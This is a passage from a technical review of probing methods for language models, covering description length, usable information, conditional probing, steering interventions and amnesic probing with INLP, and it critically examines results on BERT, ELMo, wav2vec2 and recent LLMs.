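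Later work supports the assumption of unique vectors for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right type that includes GPT-2. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, and rounding numbers to low precision could create exceptions. The proof also covers networks with random weights, so total information can't distinguish a trained model of this type from an untrained one.

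Nikolaou and colleagues could recover the input text from a model's hidden vectors. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one makes the model produce the observed vector, keeps that token, and repeats the process for the next position. It needs the model and the vectors at every position. Only one text fits the vectors, so *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, describes the difficulty as finding that text efficiently.

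Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. The comparison with static vectors serves much the same purpose as a control task. Belinkov cites *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) as showing that the two kinds of control are almost equivalent.

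In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The probe reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. For dependency relations, it fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues divide the difference between the fastText and BERT figures by the original uncertainty, which gives 4% for parts of speech and 12% for dependency relations, and conclude that BERT adds little. The choice of denominator matters, because BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about dependency relations.

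For parts of speech, BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages, though only marginally in Telugu. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and fastText left 0.23. If the vectors are unique, the true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because its vector also determines which word it represents. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data. So even their strongest probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but don't offer one.

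### The cost of sending the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the sender and receiver share a probe, the sender can use short codes for labels to which the probe assigns high probability. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits at 0.25, 1 bit at 0.5 and about 0.32 bits at 0.8. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to provide one.

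Their online code does this without sending the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seeds and training procedure, and on how to divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both sides then train on that block and end up with the same probe, which the sender uses to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks before the third, and so on. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

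L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their vectors)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 40 examples with four possible labels, and the table shows the probability given to each correct label under two representations, A and B.

| Examples | Probe's training data | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | none | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
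| 11–20 | first 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 21–40 | first 20 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Total | | | 36.4 | | 46.4 |

A uniform code for all 40 labels would take 80 bits. The probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would show no difference. The code for B is 10 bits longer than the code for A because B's probe learned nothing useful from the first ten examples. If the final probe gave every correct label a probability of 0.8, the labels alone would take 12.9 bits. Voita and Titov attribute the remaining bits to the probe, 23.6 for A and 33.6 for B.

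They also tested a variational code, which explicitly encodes the probe's weights. It describes each weight by a probability distribution instead of an exact value, and weights that can be imprecise take fewer bits. Training minimises the total number of bits needed for the weights and labels, and removes units from the probe as it does so.

On average, the saving compared with coding the labels from their overall frequencies still can't exceed the mutual information. But two representations with the same mutual information can have very different description lengths.

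### Description length against the two baselines

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's context-independent word vectors.

| Layer | Tags: accuracy | Control: accuracy | Tags: code | Control: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
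| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels take almost twice as many bits to encode. The extra bits reflect how slowly the probe learns random labels. With the variational code, the probe for random labels is also larger. At layer 1, training kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

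Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes by hand to separate part-of-speech tagging clearly from the control task. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for real tags in all ten. Accuracy also gave unstable rankings of ELMo's two upper layers. With one random seed the first layer was ahead, 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another the second was ahead, 97.48% to 97.38%. The first layer's description length stayed well below the second's. So by this measure parts of speech are easier to extract from the first layer, although Hewitt and Liang found the second more selective.

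Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On dependency relations, the probe scored 94.0% on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% on the same layer with random weights. The online codes for the two layers were 74,000 and 106,000 bits long, compared with 175,000 bits for the word vectors alone.

The results are less uniform than Voita and Titov suggest. The online code is slightly shorter for the second layer than for the first on named entities and on relations between entities, although they describe the second layer as worse on all seven tasks in this comparison. On coreference, the variational code is longer for the trained second layer (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300). Differences of a few percent between layers therefore depend on the choice of code.

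### The amount of data

Description length also depends on how many labelled examples the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy on new data) against the number of training examples. Accuracy corresponds roughly to one point on this curve, mutual information to its limit with unlimited data, and description length to the area under it up to the dataset's size. If the curves of two representations cross, a larger dataset can reverse their ranking.

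Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of d binary digits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is useful immediately but never becomes more reliable. The other is the raw digits, which are almost useless until the learner has about d examples and can work out the subset exactly. Suppose d is 100 and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding each label then takes about 0.47 bits with the noisy copy, however many labels there are. With the digits, it takes 1 bit for each of the first 100 or so labels and almost nothing after that. The noisy copy is therefore better for 100 labels (47 bits in total, against 100) and the digits are better for 1,000 (about 100 bits, against 469).

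Whitney and colleagues also found in experiments on real data that rankings changed with dataset size. They propose that researchers first choose an acceptable loss as a target, then measure either how many examples a probe needs to reach it or how much loss above that level the probe accumulates before reaching it. If the target in the 40-example case is 1 bit per label, representation A needs 10 examples and B needs 20. These measures don't depend on the size of the dataset if it is large enough for the probe to reach the target.

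### Usable information

Another response is to redefine information for an observer with limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost, in bits, that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest cost without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

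I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. The encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code.

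A network can do the same for a linear probe. Suppose that a state has two coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that the sentence is plural when they are equal. The state determines the answer, so it has 1 bit of mutual information with grammatical number. But the plural states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on opposite sides of the singular ones, so a linear probe can do no better than to give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates, the product is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

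This makes "encodes syntax" a claim that can be false, as long as it names the family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network arranges a property, such as the structural probe's hypothesis about parse trees. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure, and reject Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that the inequality makes probing meaningless.

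Usable information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs. Representations A and B would have the same amount if the best probe in the family, given enough examples, predicted equally well from both, so description length remains a useful complement. Usable information is easier to estimate reliably than mutual information, because Xu and colleagues could bound the estimation error for a given probe family and sample size, with tighter bounds for simpler families.

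*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between representations, and notes that a highly non-linear encoding can hold a lot of information in total but little usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version that measures single examples, and its value is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

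### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what a representation adds. Suppose a baseline probe on static word vectors tags 90 of 100 words correctly, and a probe on a contextual representation tags the other 10 correctly but only 20 of those 90. The second probe gets 30 right, 60 fewer than the baseline, even though its representation supplies the information needed to tag the 10 words the baseline gets wrong.

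Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both inputs. In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the representation R, and another receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance. If the joint probe in the example tagged all 100 words correctly, the result would be +10 instead of −60. With mutual information the two calculations would agree, because a contextual vector that determines the word already contains everything in its static vector. They differ for a limited probe, which may not be able to extract the word from the contextual vector.

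The method addresses Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer scores higher on parts of speech only because word identity is easier to extract there. Using linear probes and ELMo's context-independent vectors as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues measured these amounts of usable information, in bits:

| Property | Subtracting the baseline: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
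|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The suspicion was partly right. The first layer's lead on parts of speech falls by about half but doesn't disappear, and its lead on dependency relations shrinks less. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information appears to decline in the later layers when we subtract the baseline. Conditional probing shows that the information not available from the input vectors persists into deeper layers, so the decline comes from information those vectors already provided. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods give the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

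### Predicting the representation from its properties

All these measures predict a property from the representation. The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues does the reverse, predicting the representation from properties. This puts the contributions of different properties on a common scale, which decoding scores don't provide. In wav2vec2, a speech model, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. These scores don't show which property accounts for more of the representation, because the two tasks have different labels and difficulty.

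The encoding probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 word pieces for BERT and 230,000 short audio frames for the speech models, all from read audiobooks. For BERT, the inputs are syntactic features and a 100-number fastText vector for the word. For speech models, they also include acoustic measurements, speech sounds and the speaker's identity. On held-out data, the researchers measure the unexplained variance:

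UV = sum of squared prediction errors / total variation in the representation = 1 − R²

To measure a group's contribution, they refit the regression without that group and see how much the unexplained variance rises. If it rose from 0.60 to 0.63 without syntax and to 0.70 without the word vectors, the contributions would be 0.03 and 0.10. Unlike conditional probing, which controls for one baseline at a time, this method controls for all the other listed features at once.

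In wav2vec2, speaker identity accounted for less of the explained variance than either acoustic measurements or speech sounds at every layer, although it was easy to decode. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the explained variance in the top layers. Speech sounds accounted for almost none of it there, but a decoding probe could still identify them well above the baseline. A property can occupy a direction with little variance and still affect the output, so a small share of the variance doesn't show that the property is unused.

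Removing the word vectors raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did, both in BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2. Part of this gap may come from the different sizes of the feature groups. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 for wav2vec2, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. Shuffling a group of features instead of removing it gave similar results, which rules out the change in the number of inputs as the main cause. However, shuffling doesn't make a small group comparable to a large one.

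The regression may also overstate the independent contribution of syntax, because it controls for word identity only by proxy, through fastText vectors. A linear classifier could predict part of speech from these vectors only 63% of the time, even though most words nearly always have the same tag. Part-of-speech labels may therefore improve the prediction partly by supplying information about the word that a linear regression can't extract from its fastText vector.

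## Whether a model uses what a probe can read

Selectivity, description length and usable information all measure how a representation relates to a label. None of them involves the network's output, so a property could score well on all three without affecting that output.

### Training a network that has no use for the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe's score drops when the property it tests for is useless for the network's task. They trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help the network predict the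 label. They built two more datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

They call these control datasets, which are easy to confuse with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In Belinkov's notation, a control dataset replaces Dₒ, the data that the network f trains on, while a control task changes the labels in Dₚ, the data that the probe g trains on.

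For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, in which the property varied. They then trained an MLP probe on each encoder's sentence vectors, using three of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

| Encoder | Tense: varied | Tense: constant | Subject number: varied | Subject number: constant | Object number: varied | Object number: constant |
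|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless lowered the probe's score by at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the score rose. For tense, the probe scores about 83% on the ordinary network and almost the same on a network with no reason to use tense. A researcher who probed only the ordinary network might conclude that it needs tense to judge inferences, but the score would look the same if the network ignored tense. The experiment doesn't show that the network does ignore it.

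The properties were probably still of some use. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser, which matched the labels in Conneau and colleagues' data only 88% to 89% of the time, so the sorted data must have included some exceptions. The other nouns in a sentence also still varied between singular and plural, which could make it useful for a network to encode number in general.

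Much of the score came from the word vectors. The encoders started with GloVe vectors, which are static word vectors pretrained on a large corpus. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the tense score for the averaged LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random starting vectors, the scores were still similar whether tense varied (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

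An artificial task shows more directly that a network can keep information it doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, after the first letter, so that it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. When they shrank the LSTM from 600 units to 10, it did the task equally well, but the probe detected the "c" less often. A large network apparently has spare capacity, and nothing in its training pushes it to discard unneeded information.

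This design is hard to apply to language models. Almost any grammatical information can help predict the next word, so researchers can't easily construct training text in which number or tense is useless.

### Tree scores and minimal pairs in 32 models

If language models use the parse trees that probes find, then models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) tested this prediction on 32 transformers with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one respect, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

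Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes on each model. One was the structural probe. Another replaces the structural probe's matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. The last predicts which word each word depends on. They chose the layer with the best score on the Penn Treebank, applied the probe to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair, and fitted a straight line across the models:

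BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × tree score + error

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model with a tree score 10 points higher would be expected to do 1.3 points better on BLiMP. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and the tree score explained only about 5% of the variation between models. The slope was similar for the second probe (0.127) and zero for the third.

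These results are better evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models only a correlation above about 0.35 would be statistically significant. Several of the models are versions of one another (four are sizes of GPT-2), so there are fewer than 32 independent data points.

When Agarwal and colleagues analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the structural probe significantly predicted the models' accuracy only on anaphor agreement, the contrast between "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". They suspect that even this is a coincidence, because a control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well as the structural probe did on anaphor agreement. They had trained the control probe to reproduce the distances between the GloVe vectors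 of words with the same part of speech, a task designed to exclude syntax. Irregular forms depend partly on vocabulary, which makes this result less surprising, but it still shows that one correlation among many is weak evidence about syntax.

A defender of probing could reply that tree scores and minimal pairs test different abilities. A tree score counts every link in the sentence, while a minimal pair depends on one contrast. To prefer "aggravate", the model must connect the verb with "prints", but it need not connect "every" with "vase".

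Agarwal and colleagues partly answer this with a test that counts only the decisive link. They ran it on four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on sentences in which a word like "what" is the object of a later verb. In three of the sets, the structural probe's success or failure on the link matched the model's on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Chance alone could produce this rate. If the probe and the model were each right 70% of the time, independently, they would match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

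But the model may not need even the decisive link. It could carry the subject's number forward to the verb without placing the two words' vectors at the distance the probe expects. Universal Dependencies also doesn't always link the words that agree. In a sentence saying that plays "have alarmed" someone, it links "plays" to "alarmed", although "plays" agrees with "have". Agarwal and colleagues excluded such cases, which left 236 and 345 pairs in the two agreement sets. "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" have the same tree, so even with a perfect parse, a model would need information about number to choose between them.

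The reply therefore makes it harder to conclude that the models don't use syntax. But it doesn't justify replacing behavioural tests with tree scores, since the two may measure different abilities.

### Scoring the probe and the model on the same decision

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, avoided this mismatch by giving the probe and the model the same choice on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that picks the nearest noun will be right about "told" and wrong about "promised". Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

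They measured accuracy in three ways. First, they scored the model's own answers, averaging over a direct question and a choice between two paraphrases. Second, they took the output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vectors into word scores, applied it to earlier layers, and checked which name scored higher. Third, they tested a linear probe on each sentence after training it on the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show the result at the best layer. "Instruct" marks models further trained to follow instructions.

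| Model | Model's answers | Output matrix | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is to leave but often fail to use this information in their answers, but the way they chose the scores exaggerates the pattern. They took the best layer for both the output matrix and the probe, and for the probe they also took the best of five combinations of word vectors, all judged on the same 48 sentences. With so few sentences, a probe performing at chance would often score 7 points above or below 50%, and the best of many such probes would score higher still.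 The probe scores for Gemma and the tuned Llama may therefore reflect little real information, but the much larger gaps for Qwen3 need another explanation.

The probe may simply have recognised the verb. Since "promised" always goes with the first name, a probe could learn this pairing without any representation of who leaves. Lu and colleagues tested this with verbs the probe had not seen in training. For the six smaller models, the probes no longer scored high on "promise" sentences. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's accuracy at one middle layer fell only from 95.8% to 94.4% with their default inputs, so this model provides the best evidence of a general representation. It also seemed to be a clear case of a model not using such a representation. In the paraphrase test, the model was right on 58.3% of "promise" sentences, while the best probe was right on all of them.

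Most of that gap disappears when the order of the options is balanced. In two tests that averaged over both orders, Qwen3-14B was right on 93.8% and 95.8% of the "promise" sentences, although a third scoring method without this averaging still gave 50%. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct scored only 50.0% and 64.6% in the balanced tests, but its probe depended on recognising verbs. So the model with the more convincing probe result was also the one that mostly answered correctly once order was balanced.

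Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compared a probe with the model's probabilities on a larger scale. Their linear probe predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from the hidden state at its last token. They trained it on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on BLiMP and other benchmarks designed by linguists. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for percentage accuracy on BLiMP, with a single figure where both ends round to the same number.

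| Model | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79–80 | 80–81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 84–85 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77–78 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 86–87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75 | 88 |

Overall, the probe beat the model's own probabilities for every model, though only barely for OLMo-3. But on anaphor agreement and ellipsis (omitting words that the listener can fill in), the probe did worse than the probabilities in all six models. It also did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". This suggests the probe responds more to grammar than to how likely a sentence is.

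Like Lu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found more information in the hidden states than in the model's output. But the probe's better performance is not evidence that the models leave grammatical information unused, because a language model's probabilities have to reflect how common a sentence is as well as whether it is grammatical. Many people write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a good model should give that sentence a higher probability than some strange but correct ones. The probe also had labelled examples of damaged sentences, whereas the model was trained without such labels.

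In the table, the models with the best probe scores do worst on string probability, and vice versa. Six models from three families are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the pattern fits Agarwal and colleagues' failure to find a clear positive one. It also weakens the objection that their probes tested the wrong ability, because this probe was trained to judge grammaticality, which is what BLiMP tests.

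### Changing the state along a probe's direction

These comparisons all leave the network unchanged, but Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes to alter an LSTM's state while it processed a sentence.

They first used the probes to find where agreement errors begin. Probes decoded number from the upper layer's hidden state with an average accuracy of 90% when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb form, but only 62% when it chose the wrong one. This link between decoding and behaviour is much closer than the one Agarwal and colleagues found, perhaps because the probe predicted exactly the property that the verb form depends on.

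Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb and tested it at every other position. The probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's positions. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number differently at the subject than afterwards. In sentences where the LSTM made an agreement error, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the state no longer contained the subject's number. But a two-way probe that scores below chance predicts the wrong number more often than not, as it would if the state now encoded the attractor's number.

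Because the trouble starts so early, they changed the state just after the subject. They used four probes, for the hidden state and the memory cell of each layer. If L is the probe's error on the correct label and η is the step size, a gradient step changes the state h to

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

For a logistic probe with weights w, which gives "plural" the probability p, this becomes

h′ = h + η(y − p)w

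where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Unlike probe training, this step changes h and leaves w fixed. In the toy network from the first section, the state (1, 0.5) had a plural probability of 0.73 and the probe's weights were (2, −1). With a step size of 1, the new state is about (1.54, 0.23), and the probability rises to 0.91.

After the correction, the LSTM processes the remaining words without the probe. The correction raised its accuracy on verb forms by about 7 points, which is stronger evidence than any probe score that the LSTM uses what the probes read. In the toy network, the same correction makes the probe more confident but does not affect the choice of verb. The real LSTM made better choices several words later, so the probes' directions must overlap with something that affects its predictions.

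The experiment does not fully show what the network does in normal processing. The researchers supplied the correct number from outside, and a network may respond to a shift along a direction that it otherwise uses little. It would help to check that a shift towards the wrong number causes errors and that a shift of the same size in a random direction has little effect.

### Editing parse trees in contextual vectors

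The same method can change a sentence's apparent structure. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The guard saw the boy and the dog ___ running". The missing word is "were" if the boy and the dog are both running, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. In the first parse, "dog" depends on "boy", so the two words are at distance 1. In the second, the path between them goes through "running" and "saw", so the distance is 3.

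A researcher can choose one of these trees and, without changing the sentence, apply the gradient step to the words' vectors until a structural probe predicts that tree. If BERT uses the information that the probe detects, moving the vectors towards the first tree should make "were" more likely, and moving them towards the second should make "was" more likely. Because the two edits should have opposite effects, general damage to the vectors is unlikely to explain the result if both occur.

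In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy made counterfactual interventions on contextual vectors. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these interventions could change behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not robust across models or probes. A success for one model therefore can't support a general claim that language models use the trees that probes find.

### Why a failed edit is ambiguous

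Lu and colleagues tried to correct Qwen3-0.6B Instruct by steering it along their probe's direction. At each relevant word, they changed the hidden state to

h′ = h + αsσd

where d is the probe's direction, σ sets the scale, s is 1 or −1 so that a positive α points towards the right name, and α is the strength. They tested the 18 "promise" sentences that the model got wrong and 14 "told" sentences that it got right. No answer changed at any strength from −5 to 5. At strengths of 3 or more in either direction, the main effect was to favour one answer option regardless of the sentence.

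One explanation is that the model doesn't use the information. Another is that it uses a different direction from the probe, as in the toy network. Lu and colleagues favour the second explanation, which is plausible here because the probe had partly learned to recognise verbs. The model might also store the same information in several places, so that changing one copy makes no difference. Wang and colleagues found that probes could predict grammaticality from small random subsets of a model's neurons, which suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. Giulianelli and colleagues' probes at the subject worked poorly on later words, so an edit based on one of them would probably also fail if applied a few words too late.

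Lu and colleagues' second intervention supports the idea that they had steered at the wrong layer. They copied the hidden states of the two names and the final verb from one sentence into another of the same language and type. They then compared copying from sentences the model had answered correctly with copying from sentences it had got wrong. In the question format, the share of "promise" answers corrected by copying at layer 26 was 37 percentage points higher when the source sentence had been answered correctly. That layer is ten layers after the one where the probe did best. In two models without instruction tuning, the largest effect came at or near the probe's best layer.

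This shows that something in those states affects the answer, but copying whole vectors can't identify what. The vectors contain the words' meanings and perhaps a preference for one answer, as well as any information about who is to leave. A simple transfer of that information also wouldn't easily explain the results for "told" sentences, where copying at layers 22 to 24 did 35 points worse from correctly answered sentences than from incorrectly answered ones.

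## Amnesic probing and the removal of information

Steering along a probe's direction adds or strengthens information in a representation, while amnesic probing removes information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property from its representations should make the model worse at the task. If accuracy stays the same, the property contributes little, however well a probe can predict it.

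"Amnesic Probing" tested how removing a property from BERT-base's vectors affects word prediction. The main experiment removed one property from the last layer's vectors, passed the result to the output matrix, and counted how often the highest-scoring word was still the correct one.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed the removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), mainly to reduce gender bias. It starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe's weights are w, its prediction for a vector h depends only on w·h. The nullspace of w is the set of vectors for which this product is zero, and INLP moves each vector to the nearest point in that set. When w has length 1, the new vector is

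h′ = h − (w·h)w

Take w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5). The probe's score is

w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2

so the projection subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5). The same probe now gets 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 5 = 0. It would get zero for every other projected vector too, so it can no longer tell them apart. The third coordinate keeps its value of 5 because the probe gave it no weight.

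One projection is usually not enough, because other directions may also predict the property. Suppose w is a probe for plural nouns, and the third coordinate also tends to be higher for plurals. A new probe trained on the projected vectors could find the direction (0, 0, 1) and predict "plural" from the third coordinate, 5. INLP would then remove that direction too, leaving (0.8, −0.6, 0). It repeats these steps until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of that baseline.

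Each repetition removes more dimensions from the representation. After two rounds, the three-dimensional vectors in the example all lie on a single line. For a property with k labels, the probe has k sets of weights, so a single round can remove k directions.

### Random directions and restored labels

Almost any change to a network's vectors can make its predictions worse, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model used the property. For each removal, Elazar and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If random removal lowers accuracy as much as INLP does, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model used the property.

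Elazar and colleagues' other control restores the true labels. They added 32 numbers to each treated vector, using one learned set per label, and retrained the output layer. If word prediction recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage. They call this a test of selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

The restoration test has two weaknesses. Retraining also lets the output layer make better use of whatever INLP left behind, so isolating the effect of the labels would require a control that retrains the layer without them. The original accuracy is also too low a target, because accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points when Elazar and colleagues added the labels to untreated vectors and retrained the layer.

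They also tried erasing the random word labels of a control task, which did more damage than removing random directions but less than removing the linguistic properties. They regard this as an unsuitable control, because erasing such labels removes the ability to tell words apart, which word prediction needs. If anything, that makes the result more informative, because removing a grammatical division of the vocabulary still hurt more than removing an arbitrary one.

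### BERT's word predictions after removal

The table gives accuracies in percent for six properties. No words were masked, so BERT mainly had to reproduce a word it had received as input. Before any removal, its accuracy was 94.12% on the text used for the first three properties and 94.00% on the text used for the other three.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, INLP | Labels restored |
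|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

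BERT appears to use coarse part of speech to predict words. Removing this information lowered its accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while random removal lowered it by less than 5 points. A probe could predict whether a word starts a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, but removing that information raised word prediction accuracy slightly, to 94.21%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

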